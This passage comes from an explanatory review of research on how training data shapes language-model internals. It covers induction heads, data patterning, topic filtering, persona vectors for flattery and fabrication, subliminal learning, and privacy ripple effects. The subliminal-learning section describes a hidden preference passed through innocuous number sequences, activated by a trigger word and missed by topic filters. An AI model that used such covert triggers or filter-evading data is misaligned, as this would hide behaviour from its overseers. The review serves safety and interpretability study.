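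That is a simplification, but two other results fit it. Influential samples from earlier or later in training could replace those in the critical period, so the head didn't depend on a few special texts appearing at a particular time. The head also kept strengthening when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the samples in that period. The selected data therefore determined how quickly the head formed, but the rest of the text was enough for it to form.

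The structure of the influential texts also seems to matter more than their subject. The researchers had a language model describe the patterns in the 2,000 most influential samples for the smallest Pythia model and write programs to generate similar text. Adding this text raised the induction score at the end of the period by 10% to 16% in all four models. For the 160-million-parameter model, text based on patterns found with the smallest model raised the score by 9.8%, compared with only 2.6% for text based on patterns found with the larger model itself.

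### Choosing data to produce a mechanism

The reverse problem is to decide which mechanism a network should have and then find data that will produce it. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, start by measuring susceptibilities. A susceptibility is the expected change in some internal quantity when one kind of text becomes slightly more common in training. For an attention head, the quantity is roughly how much the loss rises when the head's weights vary. If the matrix χ contains all the susceptibilities, a small change dh in the data changes the internal quantities by

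dμ = χ·dh

The smallest change in the data that should produce a desired dμ is then

dh = χ⁺·dμ

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a version of the matrix inverse that also exists when χ isn't square. Suppose that one extra unit of program code raises the quantity for head 1 by 2 and for head 2 by 1, while one extra unit of poetry raises only the quantity for head 2, by 1. To raise the first quantity by 1 and leave the second unchanged, the formula prescribes half a unit more code and half a unit less poetry. Ranking texts by their effect on head 1 alone would have missed the need to reduce the poetry.

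Wang and Murfet tested this on the two-layer, 3-million-parameter model whose five stages of training Hoogland and colleagues had described. They used the susceptibilities of its 16 heads to identify tokens that continue a repeated sequence. They then trained new models, multiplying the loss on the most strongly identified tokens by zero, one (the normal weight), two or four, with four models for each weight. With a weight of zero, induction heads almost completely failed to form. With weights of two and four, they formed earlier and became stronger. Models with the normal weight usually had one induction head, while those with a weight of four often had three.

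The failure at zero weight is compatible with the recovery in the Pythia experiments, because the Pythia team removed only a tenth of the samples for a limited period, and the other samples still contained plenty of repetition. Wang and Murfet removed the training signal from the clearest repetitions wherever they occurred, throughout training. Together, the experiments suggest that induction heads need a training signal from repetition, but not from any particular text. Wang and Murfet's intervention wasn't perfectly targeted, since it also changed how the heads responded to numbers, parts of words and opening brackets.

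In a second experiment, researchers trained small transformers to decide whether a sequence of brackets was correctly nested. The training data left out sequences such as ")(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A model could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting brackets of each type. The omitted sequences show which rule a model learned, because it accepts them only if it relies on counting.

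Using the susceptibilities, Wang and Murfet identified two kinds of sequence that should favour one rule over the other, and trained 100 models on each version of the data:

| Added training examples | Example | Average accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31% |
| Nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end | (()))) | 0.4% |
| Nearly equal numbers, with much of the sequence in the wrong order | ))(((( | 49.7% |

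With the first kind of addition, all 100 models learned to count. With the second, more of them learned to check nesting. Counting and checking nesting both reject all the added sequences, so the additions changed which algorithm the models learned without ruling either one out.

The theory explains the first result better than the second. It assumes that training favours the solution with the lower local learning coefficient, a measure of effective complexity. The first kind of sequence raised this coefficient for nesting and left it almost unchanged for counting, as intended. The second kind should have raised the coefficient for counting, but it lowered the coefficient for both rules, and more for nesting. This second intervention worked, but not for the intended reason. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes to the data were too large for an approximation that assumes tiny changes.

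### Filtering out a topic

No one has tested patterning on a large language model, but researchers have removed whole topics from the training data of larger models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained three models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They left the data unfiltered for one model and filtered out documents related to biological threats for the other two. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list. These made up about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

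When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance on questions about the removed topic. Their performance on unrelated subjects didn't suffer. They also resisted being taught the topic by fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, whereas a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can usually undo safeguards that developers add after training. Filtering had kept the facts out of the models' weights, but they still did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

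Filtering whole documents also discards useful text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead, in experiments on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping related knowledge, such as biology. They labeled tokens using features from a sparse autoencoder, then used those labels to train a classifier that takes less compute to run. In the most effective version, they replaced medical tokens with a marker and ignored the loss at those positions.

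The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. For the same increase in loss on medical text, token filtering also harmed the prediction of biology text less. One reason is that relevant passages can be short and appear in documents about something else. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 learned some French from occasional phrases in English documents.

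Filtering may work better on factual knowledge than on induction heads because few other texts state the same facts, while almost any long text contains repetition. But filtering doesn't remove everything related to a topic. Rathi and Radford could still use a linear probe to distinguish medical from other tokens in the filtered models, almost as well as in the unfiltered one. Distinguishing neurology from infectious disease was harder. The filtered models seemed to represent medicine as a broad, unfamiliar category without the detail they would normally learn. Neither team traced the circuits, so these experiments show which knowledge depends on the data but not how the mechanism for recalling it changed.

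### Predicting which trait fine-tuning will strengthen

Researchers can also use a model's internal representations to examine data before training on it. Barez and colleagues describe persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as flattery or a tendency to invent facts. The method finds the direction automatically from a written description of the trait.

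Researchers can run the fine-tuning data through the model and measure how far the activations point along this direction. According to Barez and colleagues, a high value identifies datasets and individual examples that would strengthen the trait. During fine-tuning, changes in personality correlated strongly with movement along the vector. Adding the vector to the activations during fine-tuning limited how much of the trait the model acquired, which is better evidence of a causal role than the correlation.

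This check doesn't require the gradients and curvature that an influence function needs, but it is narrower because it assumes that the model already has a direction for the trait. Researchers can use it to predict that fine-tuning will strengthen the trait, but not to explain how pretraining produced the direction.

### Number sequences that transmit a preference

All these methods are harder to trust because a text's effect on a model isn't always visible in its content, as subliminal learning shows. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues. A "teacher" model is instructed to love cats and then continues sequences of random three-digit numbers. The researchers discard outputs containing anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes names cats when asked for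 its favourite animal, although it was fine-tuned only on numbers.

Nief and colleagues found that this depends heavily on the training method. The effect occurred with LoRA, a common method of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights W₀ fixed and learns a correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)·BA

The rank r limits how many independent directions the correction can use, and α sets its size. The next table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves after learning from a teacher that loved them. Before fine-tuning, it mentioned them 8.9% of the time. During fine-tuning, all the students had the model's default instructions, which identify it as Qwen.

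| Instructions during the test | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 22.0% |
| None | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.8% | 10.7% |

The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks, and it disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. It also nearly disappeared without the default instructions, in which the word "Qwen" acted as a trigger. Applying the learned correction only at that word restored most of the preference for cats and for eagles, while applying it everywhere else had little effect. The researchers traced the signal mainly to MLPs in the first half of the network. Patching those MLPs' outputs into a model without the correction reproduced the preference.

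The word "artifact" in the title may be too strong. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues could study only open models. Their results still show that the same number sequences can have a strong effect or none, depending on the prompt and on how the student learns from them, so the data alone don't determine the mechanism.

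The sequences still contain evidence of the teacher's preference. Schrodi and colleagues, cited by both Nief et al. and Barez et al., traced the transfer to a small set of tokens where the teacher's and student's predictions differ. Ignoring those tokens during fine-tuning eliminated the effect. The numbers would look ordinary to a person and pass a topic filter, so finding the tokens that matter requires comparing the data with a model's predictions. Influence functions might also find them, since they use gradients instead of content, but this would need testing.

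### Deletions that expose other data

Removing data can also affect what a model learns from the data that remain. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), researchers removed some email addresses and retrained the model, and could then extract other addresses that the original model hadn't revealed. Adding addresses also put existing ones at greater risk. Barez and colleagues report that adding one person's information increased memorisation of other people's by a factor of about 7.5. They attribute such effects to similarities between texts, because whether a model memorises one sequence depends on which similar sequences it has seen.

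An influence function scores each training example as if all the others stay in place, and researchers often add up these scores to estimate the effect of a group. The sum can't be trusted when examples interact. If either of two texts is enough for a model to learn a fact, removing one has no effect, so both score near zero, but the model won't learn the fact if both are removed. A low influence score is therefore poor evidence that a text played no part in forming a mechanism. Ablating components one at a time has the same weakness when a circuit contains backup heads.

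Retraining without a whole group of texts avoids this problem, as long as researchers also measure mechanisms and memories they didn't intend to change. But they have to choose the group first, and topic filters, which select texts by content, would miss the number sequences. According to Barez and colleagues, it is still unclear whether influence functions can identify the right data reliably enough to replace topic filters.
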